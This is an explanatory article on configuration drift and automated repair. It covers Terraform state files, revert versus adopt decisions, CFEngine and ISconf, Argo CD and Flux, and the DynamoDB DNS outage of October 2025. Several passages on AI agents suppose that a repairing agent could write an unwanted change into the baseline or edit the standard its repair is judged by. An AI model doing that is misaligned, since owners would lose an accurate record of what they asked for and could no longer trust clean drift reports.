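# Configuration drift and autonomous repair: how AI agents detect unintended changes and decide what counts as correct

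## What drift is and which records can disagree

Configuration drift is a mismatch between a computer system's actual settings and the written record of what they should be. It builds up when, for example, someone changes a firewall rule by hand, an update replaces a component, or an automatic process adds a server, but the record stays the same. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026), a short paper on a program that ranks drift by severity, cites an industry figure that two-thirds of organizations see measurable drift every week. Engineers and fixed scripts have mostly handled finding and repairing drift, but AI agents are starting to take over part of that job. These agents are language models that can call tools, read the results and take further actions towards a goal.

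The *live state* of a system is the settings and resources it has now. The *desired state* is the settings and resources its owners want it to have. No program can compare the two directly, because what the owners want is partly in their heads, so somebody has to write it down. The *baseline* is the written record that people or programs compare with the live state. *Drift* is any difference between the baseline and the live state, whether or not someone intended it. The baseline may be out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start.

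Drift is therefore different from error. Suppose a service runs out of memory during an outage, and it recovers after an engineer raises its limit by hand. The live state has drifted from the baseline, but it is now closer to what the owners want, so the baseline is what needs correcting. A system can also be wrong without drift. If a typing mistake in the baseline leaves a database open to the internet, and a tool builds exactly what the file describes, the live state matches the baseline but the database is still exposed. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, found through interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers often make valid changes outside the official process, for instance to end an incident quickly.

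### The code, the state file and the live cloud

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool uses to set them up. The leading tool is Terraform, developed by the IBM subsidiary HashiCorp. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 market share of 62% for it.

For a Terraform user, the same infrastructure exists in three forms: the code, the state file and the live cloud. Engineers declare the resources they want in the code, which serves as the baseline. The state file records which live resources Terraform manages and what they looked like when it last checked them. The live cloud has no central file. The provider offers a separate interface for each kind of resource, and a program has to discover that a virtual machine exists before it can retrieve that machine's settings.

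Terraform needs a state file mainly to match resources in the code to resources in the cloud. The code refers to a server by a label such as "aws_instance.foo", while the cloud lists the machine under an identifier such as "i-abcd1234". Early prototypes of Terraform used tags on the cloud resources to match them, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, but not every resource or provider supports tags. The state file also stores the dependencies between resources. If an engineer deletes a server and its network from the code, Terraform uses the state file to determine which to remove first, because the code no longer shows the order. By default, Terraform keeps the file in the directory where someone runs it. For teams, HashiCorp recommends a shared copy with a lock, so that two people cannot run the tool at once on different versions of the file.

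Terraform has three main commands. `plan` reads the live settings of the resources listed in the state file, compares them with the code, and lists the changes that would make the cloud match the code, without making them. `apply` creates a new plan, shows it, and carries it out once the user confirms, though the user can choose to skip the confirmation or run a saved plan. `destroy` deletes everything that Terraform manages in the current workspace. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes this as equivalent to deleting every resource from the code and then running `apply`.

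Both `plan` and `destroy` locate their targets through the state file, so someone who runs `destroy` with the wrong state file deletes the wrong resources, whatever the code contains. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide, explains that on a first run, with nothing yet deployed, Terraform plans to create everything in the code. Terraform will produce the same plan if the servers are already running but the state file is missing, because it has no other record that it manages them.

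Terraform can also compare the configuration with the settings cached in the state file, without checking the live cloud. Querying thousands of resources is slow, so large users often skip this step with the option `-refresh=false`. Terraform then ignores changes made outside Terraform, which can make the plan incomplete or incorrect, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*.

### A port opened by hand

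Suppose a web server sits behind a security group, Amazon's term for a set of firewall rules. The infrastructure code allows incoming traffic only on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. When the site fails one night, an engineer uses the cloud provider's web console to open port 22, the port for remote login over SSH, then logs in and fixes the fault. Opening the port this way is an *out-of-band change*, meaning one made outside the infrastructure code. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) illustrates drift with nearly the same case, in which an operator opens an SSH port temporarily during an incident and, through human error, the change stays in the live environment without ever being added to the code.

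A week later a colleague edits something unrelated and runs `apply`. Terraform reads the live firewall, finds a rule for port 22 that is not in the code, and adds its removal to the plan. The plan lists the removal alongside the other changes, and nothing marks it as more important than an altered label. The colleague confirms the plan, and Terraform closes port 22.

That outcome depends on how the team wrote the code. Terraform removes an unlisted rule only where the code manages the complete list. *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources* (jar-b, 2024), a design proposal for Terraform's Amazon plug-in, explains that when engineers write child items inside the parent resource, the plug-in can remove any that aren't listed. When they write each item as a separate resource, the plug-in manages those items and leaves any others alone. Teams have good reasons for the second style. For example,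 if two security groups refer to each other, putting the rules inside the groups creates a circular dependency. The drawback is that Terraform can no longer remove rules that came from outside the code, as a participant notes in *Discussion of AWS Security Group Rules for absolute management* on HashiCorp's forum.

In *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, a user named Khan described a security group with five rules managed by Terraform, to which some program had added a sixth. An ordinary `plan` showed no changes. Only a "refresh-only" plan, which compares the state file with the live cloud and ignores the code, revealed the extra rule. Both plans, however, showed an extra tag on a server. A reply in the thread said the likely explanation was that the plug-in allows for security group rules being defined in several places, so it does not immediately try to undo an addition.

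HashiCorp's *Health*, a guide to its paid drift detection, uses "configuration drift" only for outside changes that conflict with the code. It calls other outside changes "state drift", which the detection feature does not report. An extra open port can count as state drift, which seems a serious gap for anyone who takes "no drift" to mean that nothing unexpected has changed. A newer resource type, also offered by the rival tool Pulumi, closes the gap by managing the full list of firewall rules. However, Pulumi's documentation, *VpcSecurityGroupRulesExclusive* (2026), cautions that it removes extra rules only when someone runs `apply`.

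### Revert or adopt

Once somebody notices the port 22 change, they can end the drift in two ways. They can *revert* it by changing the live state back to the baseline, which in Terraform means running `apply` with the code unchanged. Or they can *adopt* it by changing the baseline to match the live state, which here means adding port 22 to the code. According to HashiCorp, the choice depends on whether the user wants the change.

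Updating the state file alone is neither. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the reader replaces a server's security group by hand and then runs `apply` in refresh-only mode. Terraform records the new group in the state file and reports success, but the code still names the old group, so the next ordinary `apply` would undo the manual change. An engineer who stopped there could easily believe the change was safe. The three records for the port example would be as follows, assuming the code manages the full list of rules.

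| Step | Ports in the code | Ports in the state file | Ports open in the live cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 443 | 443 | 443 |
| Engineer opens port 22 by hand | 443 | 443 | 443 and 22 |
| Someone runs a refresh-only `apply` | 443 | 443 and 22 | 443 and 22 |
| Revert: ordinary `apply` | 443 | 443 | 443 |
| Adopt: edit the code, then `apply` | 443 and 22 | 443 and 22 | 443 and 22 |

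All three records agree after either repair. A clean plan is thus no evidence that anyone chose the right one.

Reverting the change assumes the engineer either should not have opened the port or no longer needs it, and that the code still describes what the owners want. If the incident is ongoing, the revert locks the engineer out of the machine. Adopting the change assumes the engineer meant it to last, had the authority to make it and judged correctly. If the port was a stopgap, adoption makes it part of the official configuration, and the next person to read the code has no reason to question it.

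*Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives two examples that call for opposite repairs. CloudFormation is Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, and its code files are called templates. In the first example, a team deploys a function with 128 MB of memory, and an engineer raises it to 512 MB in the console during an outage. Another developer, unaware of this, later sets the template to 256 MB. Deploying that template would halve the memory and might bring the outage back, so AWS advises putting 512 MB in the template. In the second, a developer opens port 22 for debugging and forgets to close it, and AWS reverts the change.

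CloudFormation's standard preview compares the new template with the previous one and ignores the live state. It shows nothing for the forgotten port because nobody had changed the template. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a three-way comparison of the new template, the last template and the actual infrastructure. For the memory example it displays 256, 128 and 512, so the developer can now see that somebody intervened, but not why. Both of AWS's examples begin with an engineer changing a production setting by hand to deal with a problem, and the developer needs to know the circumstances to tell which change to keep.

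Some drift is easier to judge. In HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift*, the reader widens an SSH rule on a gateway machine from one network to the whole internet, and HashiCorp advises reverting the change. Few owners would want that setting, whoever made the change. A repair can also keep part of a manual change and undo the rest. The tutorial with the swapped security groups ends with both groups in the code, so it adopts the group added by hand and restores the one the manual change removed.

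### What an AI agent adds

A fixed script has to make such choices by rule. The program in Bhagvanthakur's paper, tfdrift, sorts drift into four severity levels by resource type and the setting involved. In a test with 62 planted changes, reporting only the top two levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security-relevant changes. Eight is a small sample, but the method needs little computation and anyone can inspect the rules. However, the rules ignore a setting's value and the reason for it. A change to incoming network rules counts as critical whether an engineer opened port 22 to one address during an incident or an intruder opened it to everyone.

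An AI agent can read the logs and the incident ticket to work out who opened the port and why, check whether the incident is over, and then choose among the repairs or ask a person. Abuzakuk and colleagues say that agents differ from rule-based tools because they can interpret logs and events and decide when and how to investigate. But an agent that can adopt a change needs permission to edit the baseline, and that permission matters more than the ability to read logs. A script that only reverts changes can do damage, but it leaves the record of what the owners asked for intact. If an agent mistakes a forgotten debugging port for a deliberate change and writes it into the code, the next comparison will show no drift.

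*Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announced a public preview of a remote server that connects AI agents to HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform. InfoQ (2026) reported that HashiCorp has also released tfctl, a command-line tool for engineers and agents, with dry runs and safeguards around destructive operations. HashiCorp has warned that an agent with write access will amplify existing weaknesses such as over-broad permissions and unreviewed changes.

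Three questions apply to any system that repairs drift, with or without an agent: how it detects drift, what it judges the repair by, and who can change that standard. For port 22, Terraform detects drift by comparing the live firewall with the code, and it misses the port if the code does not manage the full list of rules. Terraform judges the repair by the code alone, while other systems rely on a *check*, meaning any test, scanner rule, alarm or health measure used to decide whether a repair succeeded. In the port example, anyone who can edit the code, possibly including the agent doing the repair, can change the standard, subject to whatever approval the organization requires.

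## CFEngine and Kubernetes: repair that follows a written desired state

Terraform repairs drift only when someone runs `apply`. Other tools run unattended, comparing the live state with the baseline every few minutes or seconds and reverting any difference. A program that does this is called a *reconciliation loop*, and the idea is much older than AI agents. Mark Burgess started CFEngine in 1993, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in Oslo, to automate the upkeep of some workstations in the physics department. His earlier scripts had become hard to maintain because each variety of Unix needed its own exceptions.

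A CFEngine user writes down how a machine should be set up. A program on that machine then checks each item and changes only what does not match. *Testable System Administration* (Burgess, 2011) gives the example of a web server whose configuration file lists the modules it loads. The owners write a rule that the list must include the module that supports the programming language PHP and must not include a module with a security hole. CFEngine edits that list and leaves the rest of the file alone, so nobody has to know how the rest is set or who manages it.

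### Convergence and idempotence

Burgess calls this kind of repair *convergent*. Let `s` be any state the machine might be in, `s*` the target state and `O` the repair operation. In the simplest case, `O` is convergent if:

- `O(s) = s*` for every `s`, so the repair reaches the target from any starting point
- `O(s*) = s*`, so the repair leaves a correct machine alone

The second line follows from the first, but it is why a program can safely run the repair repeatedly. In *A Theory of Closure Operators* (2008), Couch and Chiarini use a looser definition, under which the repair may need several runs and may end in any of a set of target states.

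*Idempotence*, `O(O(s)) = O(s)`, is a weaker property. It means that a second run changes nothing further. A convergent operation in the simple sense is always idempotent, since `O(O(s)) = O(s*) = s* = O(s)`, but an idempotent operation may not be convergent. For example, a rule that sorts a list of users alphabetically is idempotent, but two machines that start with different users will end with different lists. Some common operations are not even idempotent. CFEngine's *Convergence and Forced Operations* says that a plain instruction to stop and restart a program isn't convergent. It would interrupt the program on every run, so the user has to add a condition, such as restarting only after a change in something the program depends on.

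Rules that work individually can also fail together. Suppose rule A puts a web server's files in `/usr/web` and rule B puts them in `/opt`, an example adapted from Couch and Chiarini. Running either rule twice in a row has the same effect as running it once. But a loop that runs both will move the files back and forth every round, because no state exists that both rules would leave unchanged. Couch and Chiarini call a set of rules consistent only if such a state exists.

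Convergence can also erase the information needed to undo a change, as *On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) shows with simple algebra. The paper treats a change to a setting as turning its value `X` into `aX + b`. Raising a memory limit by 384 MB means `a = 1` and `b = 384`. Setting the limit to 512 MB means `a = 0` and `b = 512`, because the old value no longer matters. To undo a change that produced the value `Y`, one calculates `(Y - b)/a`. This works for the increase, where it subtracts 384, but for the fixed setting it divides by zero, so the old value can be restored only from a separate record.

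A repair program needs to set a fixed value, because running "add 384" twice would overshoot. But when a repair loop reverts an engineer's manual change this way, the engineer's value is lost unless a log has kept it. A revert also restores only what the rule covers. Burgess and Couch describe a machine that loses its firewall, catches a virus and is still infected after the firewall is restored.

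### Traugott's case for a fixed order

Steve Traugott, who ran systems for a bank, objected that no set of rules is guaranteed to reach the target from every starting state. He proposed applying the same operations to every machine in the same order instead. He wrote the first version of his tool, ISconf, in 1994 to get control of 300 machines. Tools of this type keep a journal of every change since the original installation. A machine that was switched off catches up by running the entries it missed, and a replacement machine runs the whole journal.

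Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, argue that people using a convergent tool never know when it has finished. The rules typically cover a few hundred files or fewer, and the other files may differ from machine to machine. Two servers can satisfy every rule and behave identically today, then respond differently to the next software installation because that installation depends on a file no rule covers. A successful test on one server is therefore weak evidence that the installation will work on the other. They report that even installing the same packages in a different order can produce different results when the packages declare no dependency on each other.

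Their other main argument is that an administration tool changes the machine it runs on, so it may break itself. They describe using CFEngine version 1 to install version 2. The new program has to arrive before the configuration file written for it. If the file arrives first, the old program fails when it tries to read it and cannot carry out the repair, even if it is run again.

They also tell of a colleague who meant to disconnect a shared source code directory and then clear out the local directory underneath. The disconnection failed because someone was using the shared directory. His pager went off while he was investigating, and when he came back he ran the deletion anyway. He erased the development group's code, which nobody had backed up for some time. ISconf would have prevented this because it stops by default when a step fails.

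Burgess replies that an ordered list only works from a known starting point, and administrators seldom know what state a broken machine is in. In his words, "the smallest unexpected change breaks a recipe based on an initial state". He compares CFEngine to satellite navigation, where the driver enters the destination because the route may have to change when a road is closed. His slide deck *3 Myths and 3 Challenges* lists ordered sequential control as one of the profession's myths. He argues that order is unnecessary if the rules are independent, for example if one covers a file's permissions, another its contents and a third the running programs.

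Some rules do depend on each other. In another example from Couch and Chiarini, a web server must be installed before it can be tuned. A convergent tool can reach the right order by repeating its rules, without anyone specifying that order, if the tuning rule does nothing until it finds a server. In the first round the tool might try the tuning rule, which has no effect, and then install the server. In the second round it tunes the server.

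This works only when running a step too early is harmless. Trying to tune a missing server does no damage, but deleting a directory that is still connected destroys the data, and putting a configuration file in place too early disables the repair tool. Traugott's examples are therefore good, but they do not show that every change needs a fixed place in a sequence.

Burgess admits that his approach applies only partially to real systems, because software packages tie many settings together in ways that administrators cannot foresee. Traugott and Brown accept that convergent tools are better at self-repair, since they detect when a machine has departed from the baseline. ISconf is built on the assumption that all changes go through it. If an engineer opens port 22 by hand, the port stays open until some other monitoring system finds it, and the recommended response is to rebuild the machine.

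There is little evidence on cost. Traugott and Brown base their claim that a fixed order is the cheapest method on their own experience and calculations, while Burgess points to the millions of computers running CFEngine. In *Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools*, Burgess and Couch (2006) say that the cheapest approach depends on the site, because downtime costs a bank far more than it costs a research laboratory. ISconf came from a bank and CFEngine from a physics department, which may explain part of the disagreement. Convergence nevertheless became the usual approach to repairing drift. Luke Kanies, who rewrote ISconf for its third version, later created Puppet, a widely used convergent tool.

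### How a Kubernetes controller works

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, called a cluster. It runs programs in units called Pods and manages them with many small reconciliation loops called controllers. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, checks it against the setting and turns the heating on or off.

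Each object in the cluster has a field called `spec`, which holds what the user asked for and serves as the baseline, although the documentation calls it the desired state. Take a Job, an object that describes a task to run once. The Job controller handles it in three steps:

1. **Observe.** The controller watches the Job objects and the Pods that belong to them. It finds a new Job with no Pods.
2. **Compare.** The Job's `spec` calls for a Pod to do the work, so one is missing.
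3. **Act.** The controller asks the API server, the cluster's central interface, to create the Pod. A program on one of the machines, the kubelet, then runs it.

The controller repeats these steps until the task is complete, then marks the Job as finished. Other controllers do the same for other kinds of object. Several of them create Pods, so Kubernetes uses labels to record which Pods belong to which object, and the Job controller does not delete Pods that another controller made. The cluster may never reach a stable state, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, that does not matter as long as the controllers are running and can make useful changes.

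An engineer can edit a `spec` directly with the command-line tool `kubectl`. If the engineer changes the number of copies of a program from two to five, the responsible controller starts three more. It does not treat the edit as drift, because the edit changed its baseline. Detecting an unapproved edit requires another record outside the cluster.

### Reverting from a Git repository

Many teams keep that record in Git, a version control system that stores every past version of a file and who changed it. This practice is called GitOps. Two open-source GitOps tools, Argo CD and Flux, compare the files in Git with the objects in the cluster, which adds a second loop on top of the Kubernetes controllers.

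Argo CD can apply new commits automatically, a step called a sync. By default it checks Git for changes every two to three minutes, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. The team has to turn on pruning, which deletes objects that have been removed from Git, and self-healing, which triggers a sync to revert changes made in the live cluster. Even with pruning on, a safeguard stops Argo CD from deleting everything if the list of wanted objects is empty.

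Suppose a service keeps running out of memory at night, and an engineer raises its memory limit by hand from 256 MB to 512 MB. With self-healing off, Argo CD marks the application as "OutOfSync" and leaves the new limit in place. The next day, a colleague commits an unrelated change to the same application. Argo CD applies the files from Git, including the old limit, and so undoes the engineer's fix, just as Terraform closed the port during an unrelated `apply`. The service may then fail again.

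With self-healing on, the fix may last only seconds, because Argo CD by default waits five seconds before trying another sync. To keep the higher limit, the engineer has to put it in Git or stop the loop first. Argo CD also does not allow a rollback while automated sync is on, so returning to an earlier version means turning off the automation or changing Git. A later research system, STRATUS, provides a form of undo on Kubernetes for AI agents.

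Flux routinely reverts manual edits, and it can also undo the work of other programs. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a service for which Git specifies two copies. When traffic rises, an autoscaler (a controller that adjusts the number of copies to the load) increases the number to five. Flux then removes three to match Git, the autoscaler adds them back, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. This is the same kind of conflict as the earlier one between `/usr/web` and `/opt`, but over the number of copies instead of a directory.

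The post's author had encountered a variant of this on a small cluster. Git specified many more copies than the autoscaler calculated were needed. Each time Flux restored the higher number, the cluster ran out of room and another autoscaler added a machine. The first autoscaler then cut the number of copies, and the cluster removed the idle machine. The cycle repeated at every interval until it became a "SEV2" incident, a label companies use for serious disruptions. All three programs were working as configured. In the Amazon DynamoDB outage of October 2025, automation did much worse damage to itself by deleting its own plan.

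### Exempting a field or pausing the loop

Previously, Flux users could stop such a conflict only by turning off drift correction for a whole group of objects or by excluding an entire object. Either way, they also lost protection for settings that weren't in conflict. In August 2026 Flux introduced rules that exempt single fields. A team can now let the autoscaler control the number of copies while Flux continues to correct everything else, including the software version and labels. Git can still supply the starting value, so a new service might begin with ten copies before the autoscaler takes over.

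Flux also preserves a value that a person set by hand in an exempted field, and its preview command omits that field from the differences it lists. If the number of copies is exempt and an engineer sets it to zero by mistake, Flux will not correct it. An exemption rule that does not name particular objects applies to every object in the group. Anyone who can write these rules can therefore decide what counts as drift without changing the value in Git.

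CFEngine had a similar problem. It accepted only one state as correct, so it would undo an administrator's manual tuning of a web server. Couch and Chiarini had proposed a more precise solution, in which each rule would have a small set of states it can create and a larger set it will accept. A rule could then create two copies of a service and accept anything from two to ten, so it would leave the autoscaler's changes alone but still correct an accidental drop to zero. This approach requires a definition of a valid system, and Couch and Chiarini noted that many software packages had none. Exempting a field avoids that work by accepting any value.

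Argo CD has its own exemptions. Its *Diffing Customization* explains that a team can ignore a particular field, or every field that a named controller manages. By default, the exemption affects only the comparison. Argo CD's *sync options* explains that a sync still applies the value from Git unless the team also sets `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true`. An engineer could see an application reported as "Synced", assume that a manual change to an ignored field was safe, and lose it at the next commit.

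Teams can also pause Argo CD, and the choice of method matters during an emergency. Scheduled windows can block syncs, while Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile* describes an experimental setting that halts the reconciliation loop completely.

| Method | What stops | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off self-healing | Reverts triggered by changes in the live cluster | A new commit can still overwrite a manual fix |
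| Turn off automated sync | All automatic syncs of the application | The switch has no effect on an application generated from a shared template (an "ApplicationSet"), which needs a different procedure |
| Set a "deny" window | Manual and automated syncs during the chosen hours | The team can choose to let manual syncs through |
| Add the `skip-reconcile` annotation | All processing of the application | The reported status stops updating |

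The documentation lists disaster recovery as a possible use of the last method but generally advises against it. Pausing is also risky because people may forget to end the pause, and further drift can then build up unrepaired.

### What the loops leave to people

GNU (2001), the free-software project that distributed CFEngine, said convergence always brings a system closer to the configuration its user has defined and "never makes it worse." This claim is true only if the definition is right. If someone commits a memory limit of 128 MB by mistake, Argo CD will apply it within minutes. With self-healing on, it will undo every attempt to raise the limit by hand.

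The theory behind these tools provides no way to detect such a mistake. Burgess and Couch say that the choice of baseline lies outside their algebra and has to come from an external specification. In *On the theory of system administration*, Burgess (2000) derives a system's ideal state from its policy, which states its owners' intentions. To argue that the ideal state is well defined, he assumes that policy changes over weeks or months, while users alter the system over hours or days. That assumption can fail during an outage. The owners wanted a 256 MB limit yesterday and want 512 MB now, but a loop that enforces yesterday's file keeps restoring the old limit.

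Burgess concluded that carrying out a policy fully required both automation and intervention by humans or some other intelligence. He compared automation to an immune system, which responds faster than a doctor when it has the right response but otherwise needs a doctor's help. With Argo CD and Flux, people still have to decide whether a manual fix should go into Git, which fields to exempt and when to pause the loop.

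## The Amazon DynamoDB outage of October 2025: automation that deleted its own plan

A repair loop can have a correct baseline available and still do damage by acting on an old copy. This happened at Amazon on the night of October 19, 2025. The automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, replaced a new plan with an old one and then deleted the old one. No AI agent took part. For almost three hours, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region, and many other AWS services depend on it. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites went down, according to Gergely Orosz, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

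### The Planner and the Enactors

A customer's program contacts DynamoDB by name. The domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across the servers behind it. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS constantly adjusts how much traffic each one receives.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep the DNS records up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists which ones to use and the share of traffic for each. The Enactor applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. The latest plan is the baseline, and the records in Route 53 are the live state. A program continually rewrites this baseline, whereas the baseline in Argo CD changes when someone commits a file to Git.

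AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centers, called availability zones, so that updates continue if one fails. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the design in a December 2025 talk at Amazon's re:Invent conference, transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors do not communicate with each other, because that would add another thing that could break. The team considered it safe for two Enactors to write at once, but added a lock to make the system's behavior easier to follow.

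Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB. Howard's team might need the Enactors to restore DynamoDB, so it put the lock in Route 53, as a text record that names the current holder. An Enactor begins each batch of changes by deleting this record and creating it again. Route 53 carries out a batch completely or not at all, so if another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and nothing changes. Each of DynamoDB's public names, called endpoints, has its own lock.

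An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for every plan, then switches a pointer from the old set to the new one. Engineers can return to an earlier plan by switching the pointer back. Old sets accumulate, and the team worried about eventually running out of records, so after applying a plan, an Enactor deletes the sets from much older plans.

### How the address record became empty

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints, waiting and retrying if another Enactor holds the lock. On October 19, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual. It fell far behind while the Planner kept writing new plans. The table shows what followed at DynamoDB's main endpoint. Its plan numbers are illustrative and partly follow ones Howard made up for his talk.

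| Step | Enactor A (delayed) | Enactor B | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 and starts applying it to the endpoints | Works on the same plan | 109 |
| 2 | Repeatedly fails to get a lock | Applies later plans | 144 |
| 3 | Still has plan 110 | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and writes plan 110 | Starts its clean-up | 110 |
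| 5 | Has finished writing | Deletes plan 110 because it is 35 versions older than plan 145 | None |
| 6 | Cannot apply plan 146 | Cannot apply plan 146 | None |

Enactor A's check was correct in step 1 but badly out of date by step 4, and the program never repeated it. The lock kept two Enactors from writing at once, as intended, but an Enactor could still write an old plan when its turn came. Enactor A had fallen so far behind because it was waiting for the lock.

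The team had expected an Enactor to install a slightly outdated plan occasionally, which would do little harm because the next plan would soon replace it. But the team had not anticipated that an Enactor might install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately. The clean-up rule was based on a plan's age, whether or not the plan was in use.

Even then, the outage could have been short, since the Enactors were still running and the Planner was still producing good plans, but a feature meant for recovery prevented a quick repair. Whenever an Enactor switches the main pointer to a new plan, it also sets a second pointer to the previous plan so that an operator can go back to it. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. After step 5 there was no previous plan, and the code could not handle that, so every attempt to install a new plan failed.

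The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five reliability mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transactions and the rollback pointer. Each is a reasonable precaution against some other fault.

### From the empty record to the last effects

The outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. When programs asked for DynamoDB's address, DNS servers returned a valid reply containing no addresses, rather than an error. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it. The records had long random identifiers instead of readable plan numbers, which also slowed the diagnosis.

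By 12:38 AM on October 20, the engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the problem. Many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactor and did not work. They could have fixed the records without these tools, but they repaired some internal tools first because that sped up the recovery. They restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as stored copies of the empty reply expired.

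The engineers did not yet know exactly how the failure had happened, but they knew it could happen in any region. By 5:38 AM they had switched off the DNS automation worldwide. DynamoDB could run for days on the existing records because AWS installs extra capacity well in advance. Howard recommended designing systems so that people can freeze them in this way.

Other services took longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to track its physical machines. Its records of them expired during the outage, and so many needed renewing that the renewals timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management system, but a backlog of network settings then delayed new servers until 10:36 AM. AWS gives 2:20 PM as the end of the event, although it did not restore the last clusters of its data warehouse,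 Redshift, until 4:05 AM the next day.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

The backlog led another automatic system to take working machines out of service. Network Load Balancer is an AWS product that customers use to spread traffic across their servers. The automatic system regularly tests the load balancers and the servers behind them, and removes from DNS any that fail. On the morning of October 20, it put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Some tests failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system kept removing machines when a test failed and putting them back when a later test passed.

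This switching overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests, which triggered a stronger response called failover, and the automation began taking whole availability zones out of the DNS records of some load balancers. Customers had connection errors if the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled automatic failover, and the healthy machines came back into service. The engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

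The automation that managed DynamoDB's addresses had applied an outdated baseline. Here, by contrast, the automation was right to try to keep healthy machines in service, but it had false information about the live state. AI agents can also receive faulty readings, a problem that the research system RIVA tries to address.

Replacing machines automatically made the outage worse for other services. From 7:04 AM, automation shut down servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, after health checks failed, while EC2 was having trouble launching new ones. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start. The affected clusters stayed in a "modifying" state, unable to answer queries.

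### Three safeguards tested against the outage

If Enactor A had checked the plan's version again when it wrote, it would have found plan 145 in use at step 4 and discarded plan 110, and the outage would not have happened. Route 53's all-or-nothing batches seem well suited to this check. A batch already fails if the lock record has changed, and it could also fail if the pointer no longer leads to the plan that the Enactor compared with its own. But engineers sometimes want to return to an older plan, so the rule against applying older plans would need an exception, or they would have to reissue the old plan under a new number.

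Two outside engineers tested the logic with model checkers, programs that explore every possible order of events in a simplified system. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modeled one Planner and two Enactors that check a plan's version before applying it. The model checker found a sequence in which one Enactor deletes the plan the other has just made active. Younas removed the fault by making the problematic steps run without interruption. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) found the same failure when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in three separate steps, but not when it did all of this in one uninterrupted step.

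Demirbas notes that uninterrupted execution may force the other Enactors to wait for a slow one. Repeating the version check in the final write would avoid most of that waiting. Both models are based on AWS's public summary and leave out the rollback pointer. They show that the sequence AWS described can delete the active plan, but they don't explain why the Enactors couldn't then install another.

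AWS could also prevent the clean-up from deleting the plan in use. With this rule, Enactor B would have kept plan 110 in step 5, and DynamoDB would have run on outdated addresses, some of which might have worked poorly, until an Enactor applied plan 146. The rule would also protect an engineer who deliberately returns to a very old plan. But it can fail in the same way as the original version check. Suppose Enactor B confirms that plan 145 is in use, Enactor A then writes plan 110, and Enactor B deletes plan 110, emptying the address record again. The system therefore has to check which plan is in use and delete old plans in a single transaction.

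A limit on removals works without identifying the current plan. If AWS had required every endpoint to keep a minimum number of addresses, the deletion would have failed whatever its cause. AWS adopted a similar rule after an outage of its storage service S3 in February 2017, when an employee entered a command incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, it changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to stop before any subsystem fell below its required minimum.

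If a fault lasts, a minimum on the capacity kept in service matters more than a limit on how fast capacity is removed. Removing capacity more slowly would have given engineers more time during the load balancer failure, but with persistent false readings the system would eventually have removed just as much. When the readings are true, both limits keep some traffic going to machines that have failed. AWS load balancers can also "fail open", which means that past a set threshold they send traffic to any server regardless of its health status, and requests sent to broken servers fail.

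DynamoDB sometimes has to move traffic out of a failing zone quickly, so slowing every change would be a poor solution. Howard said that most new plans were for routine changes such as added capacity, which can wait for hours. He added that the fault would not have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans. His team was considering a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies. He presented this as an open question, since a fast lane that engineers rarely use might not work when they need it, whereas the existing system is used constantly.

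### What Amazon announced and what it has said since

AWS promised in its summary to fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect DNS plans before turning the automation back on. It did not specify whether these protections meant repeating the version check, protecting the plan in use, or both. It announced a limit on removals only for Network Load Balancer, where a "velocity control mechanism" would restrict how much capacity one load balancer can lose during failover. For EC2, it announced more recovery tests and better limits on incoming work.

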